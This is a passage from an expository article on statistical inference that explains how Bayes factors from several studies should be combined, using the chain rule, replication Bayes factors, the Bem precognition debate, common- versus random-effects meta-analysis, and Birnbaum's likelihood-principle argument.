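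The product can also err in other directions. If all four estimates were zero, the prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 would give a product of 676 to 1 for H0, compared with 10 to 1 from the pooled data. If two teams found 0.30 and −0.30, the product would be 220 to 1 for H1, although their average is zero and the pooled data favour H0 by 7 to 1. A product that large makes sense only if the question is whether each study has some effect of its own.

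### The chain rule

The correct calculation follows from the definition of conditional probability. Write x₁ and x₂ for the results of two studies. The probability of both under H1 is

p(x₁, x₂ | H1) = p(x₁ | H1) × p(x₂ | x₁, H1)

The last term is the probability of the second result for someone who accepts H1 and already knows the first result. That person no longer holds the original effect prior. The first study has turned it into a posterior, and the average runs over this posterior instead:

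p(x₂ | x₁, H1) = ∫ p(x₂ | d) × p(d | x₁, H1) dd

Under H0 the effect is zero whatever the first study found, so p(x₂ | x₁, H0) is just p(x₂ | H0). Dividing the two hypotheses' probabilities gives the chain rule for Bayes factors:

BF10(x₁, x₂) = BF10(x₁) × BF10(x₂ | x₁)

The Bayes factor for a third study must use the posterior from the first two as its prior, and so on. Jeffreys's remark about multiplying Bayes factors from successive batches is correct if a reader calculates each one this way.

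With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, the four studies contribute as follows:

| Study | Effect that H1 predicts before the study (mean, standard deviation) | Bayes factor given the earlier studies | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.144, 0.098 | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.147, 0.070 | 2.52 | 3.21 |
| 4 | 0.148, 0.057 | 2.67 | 8.57 |

Before the first study, H1 spreads its prior probability over large benefits and large harms, so it predicts an estimate of 0.15 poorly. After that study, H1 predicts an effect of about 0.144, which is very close to the second estimate. Each later study tests a version of H1 that makes more precise predictions, and the studies' contributions to the combined Bayes factor rise towards 3.08, the likelihood ratio for an effect of exactly 0.15.

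The last of the four identical studies provides more than four times as much evidence as the first, because the evidence a study provides for a composite H1 depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose one team found 0.30 and another found zero. If the reader sees the 0.30 first, its Bayes factor is 14.8 and the zero then contributes a factor of 0.09. In the opposite order, the zero has a Bayes factor of 0.20 and the 0.30 then contributes a factor of 6.5. The combined Bayes factor is 1.27 either way, but multiplying the two Bayes factors that the teams would publish gives 2.9.

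Nikolakopoulos and colleagues derive the rule for any number of studies and write that its conditional terms require the full raw data. For many purposes, though, each study's estimate and standard error are enough. Pawel and Held (2021), in *The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success*, treat each study's estimate as the data and assume it is normally distributed with a known standard error. This approximation usually works well for studies of reasonable size.

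### Bem's precognition experiments

The argument over Daryl Bem's experiments on extrasensory perception was partly about the width of the effect prior, but it also involved multiplying Bayes factors. Bem reported nine experiments with more than a thousand participants, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data* recounts. In two of them, participants took a memory test and then practised some of the words, and Bem reported that they had recalled those words better on the earlier test. He combined all nine results by Stouffer's method and got a z of 6.66.

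Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, calculated a Bayes factor for each of nine experiments and multiplied them. With the default Cauchy prior (scale 1) that Wagenmakers and his colleagues had used, the product was 0.632, slightly in favour of no effect. With a normal prior that put 90% of its weight on effects smaller than 0.5, it was 13,669 in favour of precognition. Bem and his co-authors stated that multiplying the Bayes factors assumes that, under H1, each experiment's effect is a separate draw from the effect prior.

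The arithmetic is right under that assumption. If all nine experiments instead shared one effect, the same default Cauchy prior would give a Bayes factor on the order of 100 million, judging from the combined z and an average effect of 0.22. Most of the gap between 0.632 and 100 million comes from penalizing H1 nine times for the width of its prior.

In *An Assessment of The Evidence For Feeling The Future*, Rouder and Morey warned that multiplying Bayes factors across experiments is "not valid" when the experiments share one effect. The published version, from 2011, adds a simulation of four experiments, each with 100 observations from a population with a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. One default Bayes factor favoured an effect and three favoured no effect. The product of all four was 0.092, or about 11 to 1 for no effect, but pooling the 400 observations gave 54 to 1 for an effect.

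They compare this to a criminal trial in which no single witness is convincing but the witnesses together are. The analogy works if "guilty" covers many possible stories. Testimony that fits only one of them is weak evidence of guilt by itself, but four witnesses who independently describe the same story are strong evidence. If "guilty" meant one exact story, a jury could multiply the witnesses' likelihood ratios, and four witnesses who each slightly favoured innocence would together favour it more.

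Rouder and Morey's solution is a meta-analytic Bayes factor, which needs only the t-value and sample size of each experiment. For each possible effect size δ, it multiplies the probabilities of all the t-values, and only then averages over the effect prior f(δ):

BF10 = ∫ [ p(t₁ | δ) × … × p(tₘ | δ) ] f(δ) dδ / [ p(t₁ | 0) × … × p(tₘ | 0) ]

Multiplying published Bayes factors does these two steps in the wrong order. For the four simulated experiments, the formula gives 49, a little below 54 because the formula allows the experiments to differ in how much individual observations vary.

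Rouder and Morey first had to decide which of Bem's results to combine. In Bem's first experiment, participants guessed which of two curtains hid an erotic picture and were right 53.1% of the time. They did no better than chance with neutral or other emotional pictures, but Bem included only the erotic result in his final tally. Rouder and Morey restored the omitted results and analysed the three kinds of material separately. They also dropped three experiments on whether people prefer pictures that they will see again later, because it was unclear in which direction precognition should shift the results.

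| Material | Bayes factor for precognition |
|---|---|
| Erotic | 3.23 |
| Neutral | 1.57 |
| Emotional but not erotic | about 40 |

(The paper's abstract gives the first two figures the other way round, but 3.23 is also the value that Rouder and Morey calculate for the erotic pictures of the first experiment alone.)

The Bayes factor of 40 combines four experiments, three for precognition and the first against it. A reader who began at a million to one against precognition should move to 25,000 to one against. Only someone who began at odds of 40 to one against or shorter would now think precognition at least as probable as not. Rouder and Morey remained unconvinced. They had set low prior odds because precognition contradicts well-established physics and biology and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism.

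Bem and his co-authors' Bayes factor of 13,669 would move a reader who starts at a million to one against precognition to 73 to 1 against. They calculate that if H1 allows only effects in the predicted direction, a reader needs a prior probability for precognition of one in a hundred million or lower to remain about 95% sure that it does not exist.

The published paper also argues against the default analysis of each experiment in isolation. All ten comparisons that Wagenmakers and his colleagues reanalysed went in the direction that Bem predicted. If each direction were a coin toss, this would happen 1 time in 1,024. If the probability of the predicted direction were equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, it would happen 1 time in 11. The ratio of these two probabilities is about 93 to 1 in favour of precognition. The individual Bayes factors don't include this evidence, because a two-sided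 Bayes factor with a symmetric prior has the same value whichever direction the effect goes.

In their manuscript, Rouder and Morey call 40 an upper bound because the calculation does not correct for exploratory analysis or unreported experiments. In *Correcting the Past*, Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012) later repeated the procedure of the two memory experiments seven times, with a total of 3,289 participants, and did not find the effect.

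### The replication Bayes factor

The conditional term in the chain rule, BF10(x₂ | x₁), measures how much evidence a replication adds to the original study. Verhagen and Wagenmakers introduced it for t-tests as the replication Bayes factor in *Bayesian tests to quantify the result of a replication attempt* (2014). It compares a sceptic's hypothesis that the effect is zero with a proponent's hypothesis, which uses the original study's posterior as the prior for the effect.

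*Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating* (Ly, Etz and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two experiments on whether great apes expect a person to act on a false belief. The researchers recorded whether each ape looked first where the person wrongly believed an object to be. In the first experiment 20 of 30 apes did so (p = 0.098), and in the second 17 of 22 did (p = 0.016). H0 is that the apes look at random, and H1 gives equal weight to every proportion from 0 to 1.

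The first experiment has a Bayes factor of 1.15, so it hardly favours either hypothesis. The second has a replication Bayes factor of 16.4, which uses the posterior from the first experiment as the prior. Multiplying the two gives 19, the same as analysing all 52 looks together. If the second experiment is analysed with the equal weights instead of that posterior, its Bayes factor is 6.9, and multiplying that by 1.15 gives only 8. However, 29 of the 30 apes tested in the second experiment had also taken part in the first, so the looks are probably not independent and 19 may overstate the evidence.

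Turning the chain rule around gives an easier way to do the calculation:

replication Bayes factor = Bayes factor for both studies together / Bayes factor for the original

Ly and colleagues recommend this route because ordinary software can compute both numbers, and the original posterior doesn't have to be put into a form the software accepts. They apply it to a study in which golfers told that they had a lucky ball made 65% of their putts, against 48% for the other golfers (p = 0.042). The original Bayes factor was only 1.82. A replication with 124 people found a difference of 2 percentage points. The two studies together gave a Bayes factor of 0.318, so the replication Bayes factor was 0.318 / 1.82, or 0.175, which is nearly 6 to 1 for no effect. Analyzed on its own, the replication gives about 5 to 1 for no effect. Multiplying the separate Bayes factors would therefore have made little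 difference here, because the original study was too small to narrow H1 much.

The same division works when one study collects data in batches. *Investigating mu and alpha oscillations as indicators of intra-individual success* reports a brain-recording study that tested 13 people and then 6 more. For one measure, the Bayes factor rose from 3.15 to 5.26, so the second batch contributed a factor of 1.67.

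A report on the second of the four teams could therefore correctly give three different Bayes factors: 0.58 for its data alone, 2.20 for what its data add to the first team's, and 1.27 for both studies together. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, a large replication project, reports default and replication Bayes factors as separate indicators.

Replication Bayes factors depend far less on the original effect prior than ordinary ones do. The table splits the Bayes factor for the four studies into the first study's contribution and the contribution of the next three:

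| Standard deviation of the effect prior | First study | Next three, given the first | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 15.2 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 14.7 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 14.6 | 0.9 |

After one study, H1 predicts an effect near 0.15 whichever of these priors it started with, so nearly all the sensitivity to the prior is in the first study's Bayes factor. Bartlett's paradox hardly affects the later studies. *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (Harms, 2016) explains that Verhagen and Wagenmakers's version can even start from a flat prior, which also gives 14.6 here.

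The drawback is that the proponent takes the original estimate at face value. Suppose the first team had found 0.30 and the next three had averaged 0.10. Starting from a flat prior, the replication Bayes factor would favour no effect by 2 to 1, because the proponent predicted an effect three times as large as the later average. Yet the three later studies are 4.5 times as probable under an effect of 0.10 as under zero. A low replication Bayes factor therefore counts against the original estimate, but the treatment may still have a smaller effect.

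The replication Bayes factor can also be high when the second study contradicts the first. If the first team found 0.15 and the second found −0.50, the second result would favour the proponent by nearly 5 to 1. A harm that large is very improbable to someone who expects a benefit near 0.15, but even more improbable to someone who is certain that the effect is zero. Ly and colleagues call this a replication paradox and resolve it by restricting H1 to effects in the original direction. Harms's extension to comparisons of several groups cannot do this automatically, because the F-statistic it uses does not indicate direction.

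Ly and colleagues also warn that pooling raw data can inflate the variance and make a successful replication look like a failure. This can happen when, for example, everyone in the replication responds 150 milliseconds more slowly than in the original but the difference between conditions is unchanged. Researchers can avoid the problem by centring each data set before pooling.

Pawel and Held ask for more from a replication. Their sceptical Bayes factor starts with a sceptic who accepts that the effect may not be zero but expects it to be so small that the original result is unconvincing, say with a Bayes factor of only 10. The replication succeeds at that level if its data favour the original study's posterior over the sceptic's prior by at least 10 to 1. In their example, the original study has a z of 3 and an equally large replication has a z of 2.5. The replication data favour the original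 posterior by only 3.5 to 1, so the replication fails at level 10, but it succeeds at level 3.

None of the four teams' results could meet a standard like this. Each has a z of 1.5, for which no normal prior centred on zero gives a Bayes factor above 1.25, so there is no convincing original finding for the others to replicate. Combined, the four results favour an effect by up to 18 to 1 with a prior of this kind. A standard that requires each study to be convincing on its own discards much of the evidence from small studies that agree.

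### Chaining published Bayes factors

A default Bayes factor compares H0 with an H1 that starts afresh, as if nobody had studied the treatment before. If a second team uses the same default, its H1 starts afresh again. A reader who multiplies the two numbers has updated the odds on H1 after the first study but not the effect sizes that H1 predicts. After the four studies, the default Cauchy prior would leave this reader at nearly 90 to 1 for no effect instead of 4.8 to 1 for an effect. (The product is still a valid e-value, which limits false alarms when H0 is true, but it is not the factor by which this reader's odds should change.)

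Publishing Bayes factors for many effect priors reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a curve that shows the Bayes factor for each hypothesised effect size, with H1 spread around that size. The curves are built from ordinary test statistics so that reviewers can combine published studies. The paper's analysis of replicated experiments treats each study's effect as a separate draw from a prior centred on a common size, which justifies multiplying. If the studies share one effect, multiplying the curves point by point repeats the original error, though a smaller spread makes it less serious. With no spread, the curve is the likelihood function divided by its value at zero, and multiplication is exact.

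A reader can sometimes recover the likelihood from a published Bayes factor. If the first team reports a Bayes factor of 0.58, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a standard error of 0.10, the only unknown left in the formula is z, which must be 1.5 or −1.5. The sign can't be recovered because the prior is symmetric around zero. Four published Bayes factors of 0.58 could therefore come from four estimates of 0.15, which together favour an effect by 8.6 to 1, or from two estimates of 0.15 and two of −0.15, which together favour no effect by 10 to 1.

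## When the true effect differs between studies

Most of the calculations for the four teams assumed that they all measured the same true effect. In practice, the effect may differ because patients are sicker in one hospital than in another, or because one team delivers a treatment better. A pooled analysis that ignores this heterogeneity will be overconfident. When effects differ, multiplying separate Bayes factors can be correct, although it gives the wrong answer for a shared effect. However, it tests a hypothesis that few readers have in mind.

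### Three models and their null hypotheses

In the table, yᵢ is the estimate from study i, sᵢ is its standard error, and N(a, b) is a normal distribution with mean a and variance b.

| Model | Formula | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Common-effect | yᵢ ~ N(d, sᵢ²) | d = 0: the shared effect is zero |
| Random-effects | yᵢ ~ N(dᵢ, sᵢ²), dᵢ ~ N(μ, ω²) | μ = 0: the average effect is zero |
| Fixed-effects | yᵢ ~ N(dᵢ, sᵢ²), dᵢ unrelated | d₁ = d₂ = … = dₖ = 0: every study's effect is zero |

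Here d is the shared true effect, dᵢ is the true effect in study i, and μ and ω are the mean and standard deviation of the random-effects distribution. A larger ω means greater heterogeneity.

Mulder and van Aert (2025), in *Bayes factor hypothesis testing in meta-analyses*, consider a common effect plausible when the studies' conditions are practically identical, as in close replications or a series of trials by one team with the same treatment and population. They consider a common effect unrealistic in most applications, which is why reviewers generally prefer random effects.

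Allowing for heterogeneity increases the standard error of the average, which for k studies of equal precision is √((s² + ω²) / k). With ω at 0.2, the standard error for the four teams rises from 0.05 to 0.11, z falls from 3 to 1.3 and the p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.18. Enrolling more patients in the same four studies could not bring the standard error below 0.10, because only additional studies reduce the uncertainty from heterogeneity. The average is also less useful to a doctor than a shared effect would be. If μ is 0.15 and ω is 0.2, the treatment does harm in about 23% of settings.

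The fixed-effects model assumes nothing about how the true effects relate to each other. As Nikolakopoulos and colleagues explain, its pooled estimate is numerically identical to the common-effect one but describes only the studies in the analysis. According to *Bias-aware meta-analysis* (2026), the estimate and its confidence interval target the precision-weighted average of those studies' true effects. The null hypothesis in the table is stricter than a zero average, and it grows with every study a reviewer adds. (Many papers call the common-effect model "fixed-effect", in the singular, so readers need to check which null a paper tests.)

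### What a product of Bayes factors tests

Suppose H1 gives each study its own effect and an independent effect prior. The probability of all the results under H1 is then an average over every combination of effects, and it splits into one average per study:

∫…∫ p(y₁ | d₁) p(d₁) × … × p(yₖ | dₖ) p(dₖ) dd₁ … ddₖ = ∫ p(y₁ | d₁) p(d₁) dd₁ × … × ∫ p(yₖ | dₖ) p(dₖ) ddₖ

The combined Bayes factor is the probability of the results under the alternative divided by their probability when every effect is zero. Here it equals the product of the separate Bayes factors. The chain rule isn't needed because one study's result gives no information about another study's effect.

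Multiplying marginal likelihoods across studies requires independent true effects as well as independent data. *A unified Bayesian framework for interval hypothesis testing in clinical trials* (2024) multiplies them across replicated studies on the grounds that the studies are independent. Its formula averages over a separate effect for each replicate, so it fits the fixed-effects model but not replications that share one effect.

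If each study's Bayes factor uses a normal effect prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, multiplying the Bayes factors tests an H1 in which the studies' true effects are independent draws from that prior. This is the random-effects model with μ = 0 and ω = 0.2. A large product therefore supports a hypothesis that a random-effects analysis would count as a null hypothesis, because its mean effect is zero.

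The next table compares the three models on three invented sets of four estimates, each with a standard error of 0.10. All the Bayes factors use a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.2. The random-effects column estimates the heterogeneity from the spread of the results and then treats it as known.

| Estimates | Common effect | Random effects | Product (fixed effects) |
|---|---|---|---|
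| 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0, 0 | 16.8 | 1.4 | 54 |
| 0.30, 0.30, −0.30, −0.30 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 72,000 |

The common-effect Bayes factor depends only on the pooled estimate, so it can't distinguish four agreeing studies from two that found a benefit and two that found nothing. In the last row, the product is very large because every study has a z of 3 or −3. This makes it very unlikely that all four true effects are zero, but the average effect may well be zero.

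A simulation by Mulder and van Aert shows the same split. They generated sets of ten studies with an average effect of zero, standard errors between 0.2 and 0.8, and heterogeneity from none to a standard deviation of 1. At a heterogeneity of about 0.75, the product typically gave very strong evidence against its null, while the other four methods mildly favoured their nulls. Both results are correct, because the true effects differed from zero but averaged out to zero. Mulder and van Aert conclude that reviewers should not use the product to test an overall effect, which is the usual purpose of a meta-analysis.

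### Five trials of early exercise

Exercise soon after breast cancer surgery may help the arm recover, but it may also increase the risk of a seroma, a pocket of fluid near the wound. *Exercise interventions for upper-limb dysfunction due to breast cancer treatment* (McNeely, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) reviews 24 trials with 2,132 participants. Mulder and van Aert reanalysed five of these trials that compared early with delayed exercise and recorded seromas. The effect is a log odds ratio, the logarithm of the ratio of the odds of a seroma with early exercise to the odds with delayed exercise, so a positive value means the odds are higher with early exercise.

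The common-effect model gives z = 2.26 and p = 0.024, a statistically significant increase in risk with early exercise. The random-effects model gives z = 1.30 and p = 0.194. Its estimated log odds ratio of 0.416 means about 50% higher odds of a seroma, with a 95% interval from about 20% lower to nearly three times as high.

Reviewers often choose between the two models by testing for heterogeneity. The test statistic, Q, adds up the squared distances between the studies' estimates and the pooled estimate, each measured in that study's standard errors. If five studies share one effect, Q averages 4. Here it was 7.77 (p = 0.101). A reviewer who keeps the common-effect model unless Q is significant would therefore report a significant harm. But the test has little power with five studies, so a non-significant result is weak evidence of no heterogeneity. McNeely and colleagues used random effects.

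For their Bayes factors, Mulder and van Aert based the prior for the log odds ratio on the assumption that every seroma rate from 0% to 100% was equally probable in each group. This prior is very wide, with half its weight on odds ratios above 5 or below one fifth. The Bayes factors mildly favoured H0 under every model except the common-effect one, and the results were inconclusive overall. If the heterogeneity is treated as known, the random-effects estimate and its standard error give a Bayes factor of about 0.3 with this prior, or roughly 3 to 1 in favour of no average effect.

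Next they tried a narrower prior, based on seroma rates of around 30%. The evidence for an effect rose under every model, but only the product of the Bayes factors exceeded 3, and only slightly. The Bayes factor rose from 0.35 to 0.66 for the third trial and from 0.29 to 0.55 for the fifth, and these two changes together multiplied the product by 3.7. As in the dispute over Bem's experiments, the product penalises H1 for a wide prior once per study.

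The p-value and the Bayes factor both depend on the model, and the Bayes factor also depends on the prior. With five trials that disagree this much, a reader who started undecided about the average effect should remain nearly undecided.

### Averaging over the models

Choosing one model carries a risk in either direction. If the true effects vary, the common-effect model overstates the evidence. If they don't, the random-effects model can understate it. Gronau, Heck and colleagues (2021), in *A Primer on Bayesian Model-Averaged Meta-Analysis*, recommend keeping both models and weighting them by how well they predicted the data. Their method starts with four hypotheses:

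- a common effect of zero
- a common effect that is not zero
- varying effects with an average of zero
- varying effects with an average that is not zero

Each of the four hypotheses usually starts with a probability of 25%. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of the data under the hypothesis, then rescales the four results so they add up to 100%. A reviewer adds the probabilities of the second and fourth hypotheses to get the probability that there is an overall effect. Adding the third and fourth gives the probability that the effect varies between studies.

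The default prior for the average effect is a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.707. The prior for the heterogeneity comes from meta-analyses published in *Psychological Bulletin* between 1990 and 2013, and has a median of about 0.22. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table below uses a heterogeneity of 0.2 whenever effects vary, and a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the average effect.

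| Hypothesis | Before the data | After 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | After 0.30, 0.30, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect, zero | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Common effect, not zero | 25% | 81% | 14% |
| Varying effects, average zero | 25% | 7% | 43% |
| Varying effects, average not zero | 25% | 7% | 42% |
| **Any overall effect** | 50% | 88% | 56% |

For the four agreeing studies, the averaged Bayes factor is 7.4, less than the 16.8 from the common-effect model alone, because the true effects might still vary. For the set in which two studies found an effect and two didn't, it is only 1.3. Those data nearly rule out a common effect of zero but leave open whether the average effect is zero.

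In the exercise trials, the averaging method raised the probability that the effects vary from 50% to 65%. This is a mild update, so the random-effects model gets about two thirds of the weight.

When studies agree, the choice of model matters less. Mulder and van Aert also reanalysed ten comparisons of how well people with and without a language impairment pick up patterns in sequences. The heterogeneity test gave p = 0.34, and all the methods gave strong evidence for a difference. Under random effects, the probability of no average difference was 0.7%. But the product's support for a difference fell as the sixth, seventh and eighth studies came in, because the data from each slightly favoured a zero effect in that study.

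Model averaging still depends on the starting weights and the prior for the heterogeneity, ω. Equal starting weights may be unreasonable with 50 studies from 50 countries, where a common effect is hard to believe. The prior for ω has little influence if a reviewer uses only the random-effects model, because ω then appears under both H0 and H1. But if the reviewer also tests whether ω is zero, Bartlett's paradox applies to ω too, and a very vague prior would favor the common-effect model almost regardless of the data.

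*Bayesian model averaged meta analysis in medicine* (2021) replaces the priors based on psychology studies with ones estimated from the Cochrane database of medical reviews, and proposes separate priors for 46 medical specialties. On the half of the database reserved for testing, the model with both an effect and heterogeneity predicted the data best on average, but only slightly. This supports averaging over the models, since none predicted well enough to make the others irrelevant. Later versions of the method also average over models of publication bias.

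Instead of averaging, one can use a single model in which ω² can be negative, meaning that the results vary less than chance alone would produce. For the exercise trials, this model gives a 92% probability that ω² is above zero. Mulder and van Aert say that extreme agreement can indicate overlapping studies, severe bias or fraud. The four invented teams would fail a check for such agreement, because if four real studies shared one effect and had standard errors of 0.10, the chance that all their estimates would agree to two decimal places is about 1 in 30,000.

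### Studies too different to pool

The common-effect and random-effects models need estimates on a common scale, but testing the fixed-effects null with a product of Bayes factors does not, because the product doesn't average the estimates. Suppose three teams test the theory that sleep improves memory. One counts the words that volunteers recall after a night's sleep, another records whether students pass an exam, and a third compares the test scores of night-shift and day-shift nurses. An average of the three estimates would have no clear meaning. Van Lissa, Clapper and Kuiper, in *A tutorial on aggregating evidence from conceptual replication studies*, recommend the product of Bayes factors for cases like this, particularly when studies are few and differ in many ways.

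Kuiper and colleagues introduced the method, called Bayesian evidence synthesis, in 2013. *Combining support for hypotheses over heterogeneous studies with Bayesian evidence synthesis* (Volker and Klugkist, 2023) describes three steps. The reviewer first translates the theory into a hypothesis for each study, such as "sleepers recall more words" or "students who sleep longer pass more often". The reviewer then calculates a Bayes factor for each hypothesis and multiplies the Bayes factors together.

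The hypotheses usually concern directions or orderings. The Bayes factor for such a hypothesis, against an unconstrained alternative that allows any effect, is the share of the posterior distribution that agrees with the hypothesis divided by the share of the prior that does. For the first of the four teams, with a prior standard deviation of 0.2, 50% of the prior and 91% of the posterior agree with the hypothesis that the effect is positive, so its Bayes factor is 1.8.

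On this measure, a study that tests only the sign of one effect can give at most 2, and the ceiling is higher for more specific hypotheses. If a study represents the theory with three variables, all of which should show a positive effect, and the prior treats the eight combinations of signs as equally probable, the ceiling is 8. A study can therefore count for more because of how the researchers coded its variables. Volker and Klugkist refer to the specificity of a hypothesis as its complexity, and their simulations focus on it.

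Klugkist and Volker (2025), in *Bayesian evidence synthesis for informative hypotheses*, simulated studies with continuous and yes/no outcomes, varying the effect sizes, the sample sizes and how researchers measured the key variables. Bayesian evidence synthesis could evaluate complex hypotheses despite differences in study design, and it performed adequately if the studies together had enough statistical power. Klugkist and Volker recommend it for theories that researchers have specified in advance.

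The condition about power matters because the product of the Bayes factors from many weak studies of a real effect can strongly favour the hypothesis that none of them has an effect, much as a vote count can. Pooling the estimates would solve this, but reviewers use evidence synthesis when the estimates aren't comparable enough to pool. Testing the direction of an effect instead of whether it is exactly zero also helps, because the width of the prior then matters much less.

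Mulder and van Aert doubt that combining evidence instead of effect sizes avoids the problem of incomparable studies. Each Bayes factor still depends on the size and precision of that study's estimate, and on a prior that researchers must set separately for each kind of outcome, such as exam passes or recalled words. They leave it to subject experts to judge whether combining the studies makes sense.

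### The alternative behind the product

A product of Bayes factors compares two joint hypotheses. The first is that the theory's prediction holds in every study. The second is that each study's own alternative holds in that study. Heck and Groot point out in *Specifying meaningful joint hypotheses across studies*, a conference talk from July 2026, that this second hypothesis arises automatically from the multiplication. It may not match anything a theorist believes.

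They consider three common alternatives for a single study: that the effect is zero, that it is unconstrained, or that the prediction is false (the complement). The example of the four teams shows how much the choice of alternative matters. In the table, the prediction is that the effect is positive in all four studies. Each study has its own effect, with a prior standard deviation of 0.2.

| Joint alternative | Bayes factor for a positive effect in all four studies |
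|---|---|
| Zero effect in all four | 16 |
| Unconstrained effect in all four | 11 |
| Negative effect in all four | 10,500 |
| Not positive in all four | 33 |

The first three rows are products. The third is very large because it compares the prediction with the claim that the treatment does harm everywhere, which is only one of the 15 ways the prediction could fail. A critic is more likely to believe that the treatment helps in some places and not in others. The last row covers all 15. Calculating it requires averaging the probability of the data over the 15 patterns of positive and negative effects, and it can't be obtained by multiplying the four separate Bayes factors. In a correction to the talk, Groot explains that the patterns need equal weights and that simply summing the probabilities is wrong. For the four teams, a sum would give a Bayes factor of 2 instead of 33.

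Comparing against a zero effect also leaves out hypotheses in which only some studies have an effect. For the estimates 0.30, 0.30, 0 and 0, the product favoured an effect in every study over no effect in any by 54 to 1. An effect in only the first two studies is favoured over no effect in any by 268 to 1. Choosing that pattern after seeing the estimates would be overfitting, but a theory might have predicted it, for instance if the first two teams treated adults and the others treated children.

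A reader can multiply prior odds by the product of the Bayes factors only if those odds concern the same two joint hypotheses. Someone who starts at even odds that "the theory is right" has usually not decided whether a theory that works in three out of four settings counts as right, and the product can't settle that. For example, Bayes factors of 10, 10, 10 and 0.1 multiply to 100 in favour of the theory holding in all four settings, even though the fourth study counts against it by 10 to 1.

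## Studies that stop or continue because of earlier results

The calculations so far assume that researchers fixed the number and size of the studies before seeing any results, but researchers often decide as they go. A team may stop a trial early because the treatment seems to be working, or a funder may pay for a third trial because the first two looked promising. Unlike a likelihood ratio, a p-value depends on how researchers would make such decisions. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this dependence is a flaw in p-values or its absence is a flaw in likelihood ratios.

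### One coin, two plans

A researcher who suspects that a coin favours heads flips it and gets HHHHHT. H0 is that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability, under H0, of a result at least as extreme as this one, and which results count as that extreme depends on when the researcher planned to stop. If the plan was to flip six times, those results are five or six heads, which a fair coin gives 7 times in 64, so p = 0.11. If the plan was to flip until the first tail, they are all runs of at least five heads before the tail, which a fair coin gives 1 time in 32, so p = 0.03. The same six flips are therefore significant only under the second plan.

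If θ is the coin's probability of heads, the probability of five heads and one tail under the six-flip plan is 6θ⁵(1 − θ), because the tail could come on any of the six flips. Under the other plan, the probability that the first tail comes on the sixth flip is θ⁵(1 − θ). The factor of 6 cancels in the ratio of the likelihoods of any two values of θ, so the ratio is the same under both plans. For example, under either plan the data are 3.8 times as probable if the coin lands heads 75% of the time as if it is fair.

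According to the likelihood principle, two data sets with proportional likelihood functions carry the same evidence about the unknown quantity. P-values do not satisfy this principle, but likelihood ratios do, and so do Bayes factors if the effect prior does not depend on the sampling plan.

Chugg and colleagues retell a story by John Pratt that makes the principle attractive. A statistician calculates a p-value for the average voltage of some electron tubes, then learns that the voltmeter reads only up to 10. No reading was that high, but the p-value has to allow for readings that the meter would have cut off. The engineer says she would have switched to another meter for high readings, so the original p-value stands. The next day she discovers that the other meter was broken, and the statistician tells her the data need a new analysis. She is astounded, because every reading is the same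 as it would have been if the other meter had worked.

### Birnbaum's proof

In 1962 the statistician Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two premises that many frequentists find plausible. Under the sufficiency principle, two results of an experiment are equal evidence about an unknown quantity if they have the same summary, provided the summary captures everything the data can reveal about that quantity. Under the conditionality principle, if a researcher picks one of two experiments at random and runs it, the evidence is the same as if the researcher had run that experiment without the random choice.

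Suppose the researcher tosses a second, fair coin to choose between the two plans. Then "six-flip plan, five heads" is exactly 6 times as probable as "flip-until-tail plan, tail on the sixth flip", whatever the value of θ. Learning which of them happened therefore gives no information about θ, so by the sufficiency principle they are equal evidence. By the conditionality principle, each is the same evidence as if the researcher had never considered the other plan. The two results must then be equal evidence even without the coin toss, so their p-values, 0.11 and 0.03, can't both measure that evidence.

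Frequentists object that evidence should also reflect how easily the method could have misled the researcher. Someone who keeps flipping a fair coin and tests it after every flip is certain to reach p < 0.05 eventually. A reader who knows this plan would not be impressed by a p-value of 0.03, and it seems odd for a measure of evidence to ignore the plan.

Deborah Mayo, whose severity measure depends on the probability of results that did not occur, challenged Birnbaum's proof of the likelihood principle in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013). She takes the conditionality principle to mean that once researchers know which experiment produced the data, they should use that experiment's error probabilities and not those of the mixture. Birnbaum's sufficiency step treats the two outcomes as equivalent within the mixture. On her reading, the proof therefore requires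 researchers both to condition on the experiment and not to condition on it.

Philip Dawid replied in *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) that Mayo had attacked a straw man. Birnbaum's premise is only that the evidence from the mixture equals the evidence from the chosen experiment, which forbids neither analysis. Dawid argued that Mayo's criticism does not affect the proof when it uses that premise. Michael Evans, in a second *Discussion* under the same title (2014), accepted Mayo's reasoning that using the two premises together violates frequentist principles, but doubted that it fully refuted the theorem. He added that Bayesians don't need the theorem, because a form of the likelihood principle follows from the rules of conditional probability.

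Dawid seems right about the logic, but a frequentist can still reject the conditionality premise as Birnbaum stated it. Birnbaum later rejected it himself. He came to think that a concept of evidence should limit the probability of seriously misleading results, and the likelihood principle does not require this.

### Studies that prompt more studies

The same problem arises between studies. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that ends with p = 0.1, and a boss who finds this promising enough to pay for 30 more. A p-value calculated from all 80 patients is invalid, and so is Fisher's combination of the two batches, because both assume that the second batch would have been collected whatever the first one showed. Even if the boss backs out and the trial stops at 50, the p-value is wrong if a smaller one would have led to more patients, because the trial never had a fixed size.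 To correct it, the researchers would need to know what the boss would have done if the first result had been different.

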